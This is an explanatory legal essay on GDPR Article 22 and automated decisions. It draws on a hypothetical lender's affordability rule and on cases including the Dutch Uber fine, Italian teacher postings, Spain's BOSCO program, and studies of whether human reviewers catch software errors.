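A process can have plenty of human involvement overall and none for some people. Suppose the lender receives 10,000 applications a year. Code refuses the 1,500 in which repayments exceed half of income, without human review, and clerks carefully examine the other 8,500. The lender could truthfully say that people decide 85% of its cases. But Article 22 refers to a decision about an individual, so the clerks' work on other people's applications shouldn't make the 1,500 refusals lawful.

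Hiring raises the same problem on a larger scale. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), describes a recruiter who reviews every candidate's score and answers before deciding, and accepts this as real involvement. It also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British HR and talent professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

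It can also be unclear whether a step's possible effects count, or only its actual ones. The lender's sorting code could end any of the 10,000 applications, but it passes 8,500 of them to a clerk. If possible effects count, all 10,000 applicants have been through an automated decision and can ask for an explanation of the sorting, rather than only the 1,500 whose applications the code ended. Counting only actual effects is more practical, but applicants who passed the sorting then can't find out how close they came to failing it.

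Early automation can limit the outcome even when a person makes the final choice. Code might cap a loan at €5,000 before the clerk opens the file. The clerk can then read every document and listen to the applicant, but can't offer the €8,000 the applicant asked for. The remaining complications that Binns and Veale raise overlap with this problem. It may be unclear where the decision takes place, and attention to the final step can distract from earlier steps.

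SCHUFA is easier to apply to the cap than to weaker influences, because a clerk who can't exceed €5,000 draws on the cap as strongly as possible. The Court didn't say how strong the influence must be, so the ruling is less helpful for software that only puts some applications at the top of the pile. A filter that discards an application because of its file format, or a timeout that rejects it when no reviewer answers, is easier to classify because either can end the application without anyone looking at it. The lender can't avoid Article 22 by calling them infrastructure.

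Organisations do describe some tools as sorting cases without deciding them. Palmiotto's *When Is a Decision Automated?* describes a tool that the UK's Home Office used to sort visa applications. The tool was defended as "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". The Home Office agreed to stop using it in August 2020, before a court could hear the case, so no judge ruled on the distinction.

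Binns and Veale doubt that courts and regulators will find an interpretation that is clear, fair and consistent for many real processes. In a 2022 review of their article for Jotwell, an online law journal, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt warned that if the AI laws legislators were then writing covered only data-driven systems, they would leave a gap where deterministic systems help to make decisions. Recital 12 of the AI Act later excluded some of these deterministic systems, which makes Article 22 more important for the people they affect.

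### The attempt to amend Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The package consisted of two proposals (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The first, which postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, became law in July 2026. The second, which would amend the GDPR, is still under negotiation. The Commission estimated that the package would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

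The proposal would have restructured Article 22 and clarified when companies may rely on its exceptions. The main concern was that the new wording would no longer contain a prohibition in principle. In a February 2026 joint opinion, the EDPB and the EDPS (2026), which supervises the EU's own institutions, asked for the changes to be clarified. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, they supported clearer exceptions, but Cuatrecasas, another law firm, reports in *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* that they wanted to keep the prohibition as the Court of Justice had interpreted it.

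Digital rights groups objected more strongly. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a European network of such groups, calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards and says the proposal weakens it. Liberties, a civil liberties organisation, pointed to the scandal over automated decisions in Dutch social welfare.

The UK's version of the GDPR used to generally restrict significant automated decisions. Since February 2026, it has allowed them as long as the company provides safeguards, except where they involve sensitive data. A British lender using variant A therefore no longer needs to show that automation is necessary for the contract, but must still provide safeguards for the applicant.

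EU governments seem to have resisted a similar change. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) went to national delegations in February, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the first compromise appeared to drop the new structure for Article 22. Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR* reported that the compromise had removed all the substance from the Commission's plans for the GDPR.

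The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The main GDPR changes that White lists in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* concern pseudonymised data, sensitive data and AI training, not Article 22. That suggests the governments want to leave the article largely alone, but the European Parliament could still revive the Commission's idea. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package, Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Negotiations with the governments can start only after that, and the existing Article 22 applies until a new law takes effect.

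## How have European authorities treated decisions made by fixed rules?

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a refusal can be an automated decision whether hand-written code or a model makes it. Authorities in the Netherlands, Italy and Spain have ruled against the operators of software that followed, or seems to have followed, written rules. However, the Court of Justice, the French Constitutional Council and the Finnish parliament have preferred written rules to software that learns, and allow some decisions to be automated only if people set the rules in advance.

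### Uber's automatic deactivations

In August 2026 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest fine so far for a breach of Article 22. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts after low customer reviews or signs of fraud, and made the deactivation permanent if the reviews stayed low.

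Uber's software treated drivers as fraudulent if, for example, they seemed to have taken unnecessary detours to raise the fare or accepted trips they didn't intend to complete (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Either could have an innocent explanation, such as a closed road, but nobody looked for one before the software blocked the account. "There was no human assessment here," the Dutch regulator, the AP, said in a statement quoted in *When the Algorithm Fires You* (Paganini, 2026).

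CNIL, the French data protection authority, worked with the AP on the case. Its *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the deactivations were significant enough for Article 22 because a driver with a blocked account can't take rides or earn money from them. This applies to temporary deactivations too, so the AP did not have to find that a driver had lost the account for good.

The AP also found that Uber had told drivers too little about its automated decisions, in breach of Article 13. The case began when 171 French drivers complained through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group. Clavey (2026) reports in *Uber : 825 millions d'euros d'amende pour la suspension automatique de chauffeurs* that their complaint described identical automatic messages. A driver who receives a standard message can't tell which trip looked like a detour, and so can't explain it.

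Uber has appealed, and no court has ruled yet. The company calls the fine disproportionate and says only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and leaves out the fraud suspensions. The number of drivers may be relevant to the size of the fine, but a decision about a single driver can breach Article 22. PPC Land, a news site about online advertising, calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, below the maximum of 4%.

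Uber and the AP also disagree about the facts. Uber told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, while the AP says that software sometimes made them. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports Uber's position as being that it "no longer" deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone. This suggests that it once did, although the wording may be the journalist's. Uber reportedly defended the temporary suspensions by saying that they were usually brief, which doesn't answer the finding that software imposed them without human review.

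### How fixed was the ratings rule?

It isn't certain that the rule in the Uber case was a simple cut-off. The official summaries of the decision refer only to reviews that were "too low" and don't give a minimum rating. "Threshold" is PPC Land's word for the trigger. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* noted that neither the AP nor Uber had published the full decision when the fine became public.

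Uber's own documents from the same period suggest that it was. *Private Ordering of Online Platforms in Smart Urban Mobility* (Ducato, 2020) studied the company's rules for Belgium. Passengers gave drivers one to five stars, and Uber used the arithmetic mean as each driver's rating. Its guidelines said that "there is a minimum average rating in each city" where applicable, and that drivers below it "may lose access" to the app. Ducato could not find the minimum in the documents. Uber said it varied between cities because people in different places rate each other differently.

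If the software applied such a minimum directly, the ratings rule was as fixed as the lender's 40% rule. It resembled variant C, in which the applicant types in the income, because the ratings came from passengers, not from a model. But "may lose access" could mean that a person made the decision or that the code checked further conditions. The guidelines are therefore good evidence of a fixed minimum, but weaker evidence of what happened to a driver who fell below it.

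A simple average can still go wrong. Suppose the minimum in a city is 4.60, and a driver has exactly that average after 100 ratings (460 stars). The next passenger is annoyed by a traffic jam and gives one star. The new average is 461 ÷ 101 ≈ 4.56, which is below the minimum. Ducato found that Uber recorded complaints about traffic without counting them against the driver. But if the passenger selects "driving" as the reason, the rating counts. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, and only someone who asked about the trip could discover that the passenger was really annoyed by traffic.

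Less is known about the fraud checks. Uber could have written a rule that flagged any trip more than a certain percentage longer than the shortest route, or it could have trained a model on past fraud. A trained model would make the arrangement resemble variant B, with a model's score and a fixed consequence. The AP's published reasoning doesn't depend on which method Uber used. The AP applied the same prohibition to fraud flags and low ratings because software had blocked the account and no person had considered whether it should.

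This also limits what the case can prove about fixed rules. It is a strong example of a regulator ignoring the distinction between AI and other software, but the regulator didn't rule that a particular threshold was unlawful. Uber could presumably have kept the same minimum rating if a person had properly reviewed each case. How thorough that review must be is a separate question. Dutch judges had already faced it in an Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruling on deactivated Uber drivers, which WageIndicator's *April 2023* recorded.

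### Italian teachers and their unexplained postings

Italian courts have gone further and reviewed the rule itself. After a school reform in 2015, the education ministry used software to assign thousands of newly hired teachers to posts around the country. Some teachers who had asked for upper secondary schools received posts in lower secondary schools, in provinces far from home, and could not find out why.

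The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled in their favour in April 2019 (judgment 2270/2019). The court accepted automation in principle. It thought software suited large, standardised procedures that use verifiable data and leave no room for discretion, and could make them faster and more impartial. But it regarded the algorithm as an administrative rule in mathematical form. Because people had written the rule, it had to be as transparent, reasonable and proportionate as any other ministry rule.

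On this view, officials exercise their judgement when they design the software. They must anticipate unusual cases and keep testing and correcting the program. The Council of State also required the algorithm to be fully knowable. Teachers must be able to learn who created it, how they developed it, how it reaches a decision and which data it treats as relevant. The explanation must make sense to people who don't read code, and a judge must be able to check both the rule and its application. The ministry had not met these requirements, so the Council ruled the postings invalid.

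An invented example shows why a list of the criteria might not be enough. A ministry fills teaching posts in two rounds, each in order of points, highest first. Anna, with 90 points, is in the first round, when the only free posts are 800 kilometres away. Bruno, with 60 points, is in the second, after posts open up in the home town they share. The software follows the ranking correctly in each round, but Bruno gets the better post with fewer points. Anna can't discover this from her own score without also knowing the order of the steps, which is as much a part of the rule as the points.

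In December 2019, the Council of State decided another dispute about teachers, over transfers between schools. A lower court in Rome had objected in principle to leaving such decisions to an impersonal procedure. In judgment 8472/2019, the Council of State rejected that objection and accepted that public bodies could use algorithms even for decisions involving discretion. It set limits based partly on the GDPR. People must be able to know that an automated process is deciding about them and understand how it works. The decision must not be left to the algorithm alone, so a person must be able to check it and confirm or overrule it. The algorithm must not discriminate.

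On trade secrets, the Council of State held that a company supplying software for the exercise of public power has to accept the transparency that comes with it. This is stricter than the case-by-case weighing that the Court of Justice later required in the dispute over CK's €10 phone contract. The difference is understandable, since a phone company doesn't exercise public power.

### BOSCO and the right to read the code

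Spain's leading case is about a program called BOSCO, which checks whether a household qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable consumers. Electricity companies receive the applications and use the government's software to check them against legal conditions such as income, family size or type of pension. Such a program has little need for machine learning, because officials translate the conditions into code.

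Civio, a Spanish foundation that campaigns for transparency, had built a tool to help people check whether they were entitled to the discount. It then heard from people who seemed to qualify but had been turned down by BOSCO. In 2018 it asked the government for the program's technical specification, test results and source code. Spain's transparency council ordered the release of the specification and test results but not the code, which it considered protected by intellectual property.

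Two courts agreed that the code could stay secret. The first reasoned that an administrative body, not a computer program, made the decision, and that anyone who disagreed with a refusal could challenge it in the usual way. This argument resembles SCHUFA's claim that it only supplied information. It also depends on households suspecting the software when they are refused an electricity discount without explanation, and considering the discount worth a lawsuit.

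The Supreme Court reversed those rulings in September 2025 (judgment 1119/2025) and gave Civio access to the source code. It regarded transparency about automated decisions as part of the public's right to information, and held that this right becomes more important as public authorities rely on software to grant or refuse benefits. People need to be able to check whether a program follows the law it is supposed to apply.

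The Supreme Court found that intellectual property didn't outweigh that interest, because the state had BOSCO built to perform a public task and doesn't sell it in competition with anyone. The government had also argued that publication would help hackers, since the program is connected to databases of personal information. The court did not accept that this general risk justified complete secrecy, and noted that outside scrutiny can help people find weaknesses as well as exploit them.

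This case began with a request for information by an organisation, Civio, whereas the Uber and Italian cases began with challenges by people who had suffered from a decision. Civio did not have to show that the program had wronged it, which makes the judgment particularly useful against errors that affect many people slightly, because no single household has much reason to pay for an investigation. The judgment doesn't entitle everyone to the source code of every public program, because courts still have to weigh the interests in each case. A court could well refuse to release the source code of a program for detecting tax fraud.

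### Authorities that prefer written rules

In other cases, authorities have allowed automation partly because people could set and understand the rules in advance. The Court of Justice took this view in June 2022 in *Ligue des droits humains*, Case C-817/19, which concerned an EU directive on passenger name records, the booking data that airlines hold. (The case is named after a Belgian organisation, not the French group that complained about Uber.) The directive lets authorities compare these records with databases and "pre-determined criteria" to identify passengers who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime.

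Such criteria might combine a route, a form of payment and a very short stay. The Court held that the word "pre-determined" excludes self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It was also concerned that if nobody can tell why a program selected a passenger, the official reviewing the match can't assess it properly and the passenger can't challenge it effectively in court.

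The first of these two reasons might not exclude a model that its developers trained once and then froze, because such a model can't change its own criteria. The second reason might still exclude it, because its billions of parameters would be just as hard to explain as those of a model that kept learning. Lawyers can therefore disagree about whether the ruling bans all machine learning from this task or only systems that change while in use.

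The French Constitutional Council had made a similar distinction in June 2018, in decision 2018-765 DC. A new data protection law allowed public authorities to make some individual decisions by algorithm alone. Senators objected that officials would give up their power of judgement to machines that could set their own rules. The Council replied that the law only let authorities apply rules and criteria they had defined in advance, and it upheld the provision.

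It did so because of several safeguards. The authority must state in the decision that it used an algorithm, and must explain the algorithm's main features on request. If it can't explain how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it can't base a decision on the algorithm alone. The person can ask the authority to reconsider, and the authority can't rely only on the algorithm when it does. The authority also can't use sensitive data in decisions based only on an algorithm.

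The Constitutional Council added that officials must understand the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to a person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it was applied to them. It concluded that an authority can't rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. The wording leaves the same doubt about frozen models. An authority could approve each new version of a model, but it would still have to explain in detail how the model was applied to an individual.

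Finland has written a preference for fixed rules into its general law on administrative procedure. In 2019, a deputy parliamentary ombudsman criticised the tax administration for making automated decisions without a proper legal basis. Finnish officials are personally accountable for their decisions, and one concern was that it was unclear who answered for a decision that no official had made. Amendments that took effect in May 2023 allow an authority to decide a matter automatically if nothing in it needs individual consideration. The decision must follow processing rules that people have drawn up in advance based on the applicable law.

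Under the Finnish approach, officials still exercise judgement, but they do so earlier, when they decide which cases are simple enough to automate and what the outcome should be. Staff handle the rest. Companion rules require authorities to document and test the automated process and make someone responsible for it. People must also generally have a free way to ask for a correction if a decision goes against them.

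Finland's condition closely resembles the exclusion in recital 12 of the EU's AI Act for systems that follow rules written only by people, so much of the software that qualifies under the Finnish law is probably not AI under the Act. Finland's parliament wrote duties of documentation, testing and accountability specifically for such software, so it evidently thought the software needed oversight.

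Variant A would fit badly into the Finnish scheme if a public authority used it to decide on benefits. People wrote the 40% rule, but nobody wrote a rule for how the model recognises an income on a payslip. The income the model reads would determine the result, just as it does for the lender, although the authority could reply that the model only supplies a fact.

### Why a preference for fixed rules calls for inspection

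One group of decisions treats written rules as safe enough to automate, and the other finds fault with authorities and companies that automated them. The two groups are consistent if the advantage of a written rule is that people can examine it. The French and Finnish conditions make sense only if officials understand and check their rules, and the Court of Justice's objection to opaque software would apply equally to a simple rule that nobody is allowed to see. In either case, a teacher whom the ministry sent 800 kilometres away couldn't find out why.

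The Court of Justice drew a similar conclusion in the passenger case. Authorities don't have to show travellers the criteria during the administrative procedure, but travellers must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work, so that they can decide whether to go to court. If a traveller does go to court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria, and so must the traveller unless state security is at stake. Criteria can therefore sometimes be inspected without being published. Publishing a list of suspicious travel patterns could help smugglers, whereas knowing the exact conditions for an electricity discount only helps people apply for it correctly.

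BOSCO is a good test of this argument. After obtaining technical documents about the program, Civio reported that BOSCO was refusing the discount to some eligible widowed pensioners and large families. The program applied the legal conditions incorrectly even though its rules were fixed and officials could read them at any time. People outside the government found the errors by comparing what the program did with what the law required.

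Errors of this kind are also unusually easy to find once someone looks. If a program refuses every widowed pensioner of a certain kind, one well-chosen test case exposes the mistake for all of them. A model that misreads 2% of payslips at random is harder to catch. The chance of seeing at least one error in *n* tests is

1 − 0.98ⁿ,

so a tester needs 149 payslips to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. The same regularity that makes a faulty rule harmful to a whole group makes inspection cheap, which is a better argument for requiring it than for trusting the rule without it.

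BOSCO also suggests that inspectors need more than source code. Civio found the errors before it had won access to the code, using the specification and an understanding of who was entitled to the discount. The code can show whether the program follows its specification, but not whether the specification follows the law or whether a tax database holds the wrong income for someone.

A readable rule can also be inaccurate. In the passenger case, the Court of Justice cited European Commission figures for 2018 and 2019 showing that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated checks turned out, after individual review, to be wrong matches. Some of those matches came from comparisons with databases rather than from the criteria, so the figure isn't an error rate for fixed rules alone. Excluding self-learning software wasn't enough for the Court, which also required authorities to have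 a person review every match before acting on it and to update the criteria regularly to reduce the number of innocent people selected.

The strongest rights of inspection apply to public bodies. The Italian and Spanish judgments are based largely on a state's duties to its citizens, and neither would let a foundation demand the code behind a private lender's 40% rule. The lender's applicants have a right to an explanation under the GDPR, but only of their own cases, so a mistyped limit could go unnoticed for much longer than the errors in BOSCO.

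## How much human involvement is enough?

Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply to a refusal if a person takes a meaningful part in the decision. The lender could therefore switch from variant A to variant D, in which a clerk confirms each refusal, and argue that its software no longer makes automated decisions. Whether the argument works depends on what the clerk sees, what they may change and how carefully they review each refusal. Regulators broadly agree on the standard, but official figures and experiments suggest that many reviewers don't meet it.

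### A reviewer who can change the result

European authorities take their test from guidelines that the Article 29 Working Party adopted in 2017 and revised in February 2018. The European Data Protection Board has endorsed the guidelines, which lawyers often call WP251 after their document number. Under these guidelines, a company can't escape Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated.

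To count, a review must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. For example, the Working Party says Article 22 doesn't apply when a system in effect produces a recommendation, and a person reviews it and takes other factors into account before making the final decision. The company should also record the level of human involvement, and the stage at which it happens, in its data protection impact assessment (a written analysis of the risks to people's data).

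A reviewer can meet part of this test and fail the rest. A branch manager might have authority to overturn refusals but never open a file. A junior clerk might study every file and notice the mistakes, but have no way to correct them in the software.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch authority that later fined Uber, thought the test needed more detail. It wrote in its *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) that nobody had yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful. After asking companies, experts and others for comments, it released practical guidance that July. Its press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), mentions loan applications and online job applications as typical uses.

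The AP had already advised that using software only to select cases for a person to examine is lawful without a specific statute if the organisation has investigated and dealt with the risk of discrimination beforehand, reassesses it periodically, and has a person meaningfully review the selected cases (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). By analogy, the lender's code could flag every application above 40% for a clerk to decide. The flag must then leave the outcome open, which is harder if the clerk's screen already shows the word "refused".

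### Two employees in Kraków

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the test on 4 April 2023, when it ruled on three cases that drivers had brought against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. In one case, Uber had permanently deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber told the court that its software used dozens of rules to look for fraud and that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required these employees to examine other facts as well as the software's output.

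On paper, this procedure resembles what the Working Party wanted, and a lower court had accepted it in 2021. EU Law Analysis (2021) explains that the drivers hadn't contested Uber's description, and Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven.

The appeal court looked at what the employees had actually done and found that Uber had made three of the four decisions solely by automated means. Biber's *Between Humans and Machines* (2024) reports that the court wasn't persuaded that the human contribution was "much more than a purely symbolic act". According to *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), a statement by Worker Info Exchange, which supported the drivers, the risk team worked in Kraków, Poland, and Uber had not explained what qualifications or knowledge its members had. WageIndicator adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases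 in which the team had talked to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent.

The court reached a different conclusion about the fourth driver because Uber had interviewed that driver before the deactivation. The software and the risk team were presumably the same in all four cases. But an interview lets the reviewer hear information the software doesn't have, such as the reason for a series of cancelled trips. It is also much easier to prove afterwards than a few minutes of thought at a screen.

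The court rejected the fourth driver's request for an explanation, though the other three succeeded, because it limited that GDPR right to solely automated decisions. In the Ola case, the court ordered the company to explain its use of fraud scores and earnings profiles.

In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the rulings, Metikoš (2023) criticises this limit because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. He prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for such information even though the decision was not fully automated.

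On the Dutch court's reading, a lender that adds a conscientious clerk makes a correct decision more likely but no longer owes the applicant this explanation. The applicant could still ask for the extracted income figure.

### Scoring job-seekers in Austria and Poland

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began developing a system in 2016 to estimate job-seekers' chances of finding work. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) describes its cut-offs. People were in the high group if their estimated chance of working for three months within the next seven was at least 66%, and in the low group if their estimated chance of working for six months within the next two years was less than 25%. Everyone else was in the middle group, on which the AMS planned to concentrate its more expensive training.

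The arrangement resembles variant B, with a statistical score and fixed cut-offs, except that an adviser sees the result and talks to the job-seeker. According to *Ro 2021/04/0010* (2023), a ruling by Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (the Verwaltungsgerichtshof), the AMS's internal rules require advisers to discuss the person's wishes, career so far and reasons for being unemployed. The data protection authority banned the system in 2020, a lower court lifted the ban, and the case then went to the Supreme Administrative Court.

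That court ruled in December 2023, two weeks after the Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) later summarised the ruling as holding that profiling is itself an automated decision if its result largely guides what someone else then does and so significantly affects the person profiled. Even with an adviser at the end of the process, the scoring may therefore already be the decision if advisers nearly always follow the score.

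The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned the earlier judgment and asked for a new review. On 1 September 2025, the lower court again ruled for the AMS. According to Eurofound's *Austrian court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025), the court found that advisers kept full authority to decide. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* adds that advisers had to document any disagreement with job-seekers about their prospects and explain their reasoning, and that each office had an ombudsman for complaints.

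These are good safeguards, but they mostly concern what advisers are allowed and required to do. Poland had a similar system, and figures from its job centres show that staff who have authority may rarely use it.

From 2014, Polish job centres interviewed unemployed people with a standard questionnaire. Software scored the answers and assigned each person to one of three profiles, which determined what help they could get. People in the third profile were eligible for very little. Clerks could change the profile, but AlgorithmWatch, a research organisation, reported in 2019 that they did so in only 0.58% of cases, reportedly because they lacked time, feared trouble with their supervisors if a change turned out badly, or trusted the computer to be objective.

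Reviewers may change few of the software's decisions because they are careless or because the software is nearly always right. The second explanation is hard to believe in the Polish case, because the profile was supposed to reflect how far someone was from getting a job and how ready they were to work. Two experienced clerks interviewing the same people would probably disagree about that more than once in 170 cases.

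Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in June 2018 because parliament had left it to a ministerial regulation, rather than a statute, to specify which personal data the profiling used. The ruling therefore offers little guidance on how much a clerk must do, although the case provides some of the best evidence on that question. The government abolished the profiling in 2019.

### The British statute

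The UK has written the test into legislation. Articles 22A to 22D have replaced Article 22 in *Rights of the data subject*, a chapter of the UK GDPR. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles apply from 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive.

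The statute doesn't define "meaningful", but the ICO, the UK regulator, proposes criteria in a draft guide, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM stands for automated decision-making). The reviewer should

- assess the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter it
- understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
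- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should do this for every decision, because spot checks leave some people's cases unchecked. Having a clerk type in the data isn't enough human involvement either, so the refusal in variant C would still be solely automated if one of the lender's employees entered the applicant's income for them.

The ICO singles out profiling because reviewers may find it hard to explain or challenge. Fixed rules have an advantage here, because a clerk can check the figures in variant D against the payslip but has no similar way to check the risk score in variant B.

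The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) calls a review before the decision "human involvement" and a review after a complaint "human intervention". Involvement keeps the decision outside the rules on automated decisions, while intervention is a right that people have once a solely automated decision has been made about them. A lender can't satisfy the involvement requirement by offering to review disputed refusals, because many applicants won't dispute theirs.

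A British lender that fails the test can usually keep refusing loans automatically. But under Article 22C, it must tell applicants about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a person to review it.

The ICO's interpretation could still change. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) noted in August that the guidance was still a draft. The ICO must also prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, and courts will have to take that code into account. Article 22D also allows the government, with Parliament's approval, to make regulations that specify which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful.

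Employers seem to overestimate their involvement in automated hiring decisions. In its study of automated recruitment, the ICO found that most employers believed their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that the tools were making them. In one of its case studies, software marks candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review every score, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards the rejections of red candidates as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button and properly reviewed other candidates in the same process.

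Recruiters in the EU may soon have to answer similar questions. The European Data Protection Board has chosen recruitment for its 2027 coordinated enforcement action, in which national authorities examine the same subject in parallel.

### Does the person who wrote the rule count?

If the lender uses a fixed rule instead of a model, it could argue that a person did decide, only earlier. Suppose its credit committee spent a month studying defaults and the hardship that unaffordable loans cause, then chose a limit of 40%. If the committee had told 50 clerks to refuse everyone above that limit, most people would call the refusals human decisions, even though the clerks only did arithmetic. The lender could say the same of refusals made by code, since the code does only what the clerks would have done.

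Some authorities have accepted part of this reasoning. Italy's Council of State held that officials exercise their judgement when they design the software, and Finland's law on automated decisions rests on a similar idea. The ICO's draft also comes close to this view, because it doesn't regard every automated output as a decision. It gives the example of a business that decides in advance which payment cards it accepts. When the system rejects a card, it is only applying a decision that a human has already made.

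Yet the same draft rejects the argument that designing a system counts as meaningful involvement. Design happens long before the system deals with anyone, so the designer can't influence a particular person's outcome. In its recruitment study, the ICO applies this reasoning to managers and psychologists who help configure how candidates are scored.

For example, a loan applicant started a job at €2,400 a month halfway through March, so her first payslip shows €1,200. Her repayments are €600. The code calculates that they take 50% of her income and refuses the loan, but from April they will take only 25%. The committee may have thought hard about the right limit without considering people who start work mid-month. Anyone who opened her file could see the problem from the start date.

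The committee could write a better rule, with an exception for incomplete months. That would help her, but the next applicant might have an unpaid week of sick leave or a one-off deduction. Finland's law leaves such cases to staff. In its 2024 advice, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens makes the related demand that automated decision-making itself take citizens' interests into account.

The lender's argument is even weaker for the original applicant in variant A. The committee decided that people whose repayments are exactly 40% of their income should get a loan, and this applicant was one of them. The refusal contradicts that judgement, so the lender can hardly present it as the committee's decision.

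The wording of the law also points against counting a rule's author as the human involved. Article 22 of the GDPR concerns a decision that affects a particular person, and its UK replacement refers to a significant decision "in relation to a data subject". When the committee chose 40%, it set a policy for future applicants. Every hand-written rule has an author, so if authors counted, no refusal under such a rule would be solely automated. Recital 71's example of an automatically refused online credit application would then cover only lenders that use models, but nothing in the recital suggests that limit. In the Uber case, someone had written the dozens of fraud rules, but the Amsterdam court looked at what the risk team did with each driver's case.

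The draft doesn't make clear how far the payment-card example extends, but the ICO probably wouldn't apply it to the 40% rule. The ICO says that decisions involve an evaluation or analysis of personal information, as an affordability check does, and it lists the automatic refusal of online credit among decisions with significant effects. A public authority might have a better chance of relying on the example if its program refuses a benefit to anyone over a statutory income limit, because it could argue that Parliament made the decision and the program only applied it.

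If that argument succeeded, an error like those in Spain's BOSCO program could fall outside the UK's safeguards for automated decisions. The ICO could prevent this in the final guidance by limiting the example to rules that don't assess a person's circumstances. The same argument is weaker in the EU because the Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly in SCHUFA.

The judgement people exercise in advance, when they set a rule, is a good reason to permit some automated decisions, especially when a fixed rule treats people more consistently than 50 clerks would. But the decisions are still automated, and people with unusual circumstances or wrong data still need someone who can look at their case.

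### Do reviewers catch errors?

The legal test assumes that a competent person with authority and the relevant data will notice when the software is wrong. Experiments on whether people do notice have had mixed results, and the differences between the experiments suggest what a useful review requires.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the largest study close to the lender's situation. In it, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with the help of AI recommendations. Some used a system that discriminated, and others used one designed to be fair. The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In later interviews, participants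 said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the study found that they needed guidance on when to override a recommendation.

This result is discouraging for anyone who relies on clerks to prevent bias, but we can't infer from it how well they would catch a misread payslip. Discrimination often doesn't show in a single file, because a reviewer who sees one rejected woman can't tell that the system rejects similar men less often. To spot a misread payslip, the reviewer only has to compare two numbers in the same file, such as €2,400 and €2,350.

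A wrong suggestion can mislead reviewers even when they have the original evidence in front of them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with advice they believed came from an AI system. The advice was deliberately wrong for 12 of the scans. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the advice was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%. Reading a payslip takes less judgement than reading a scan, so the lender's clerks should do better than the radiologists if they look at the document before they see the software's answer.

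People outside the laboratory can be more sceptical. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who screened calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A fault had caused the county's software to show some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding the software could require a supervisor's approval. They didn't know about the fault, but they could compare the score with the caller's allegations and the family's records.

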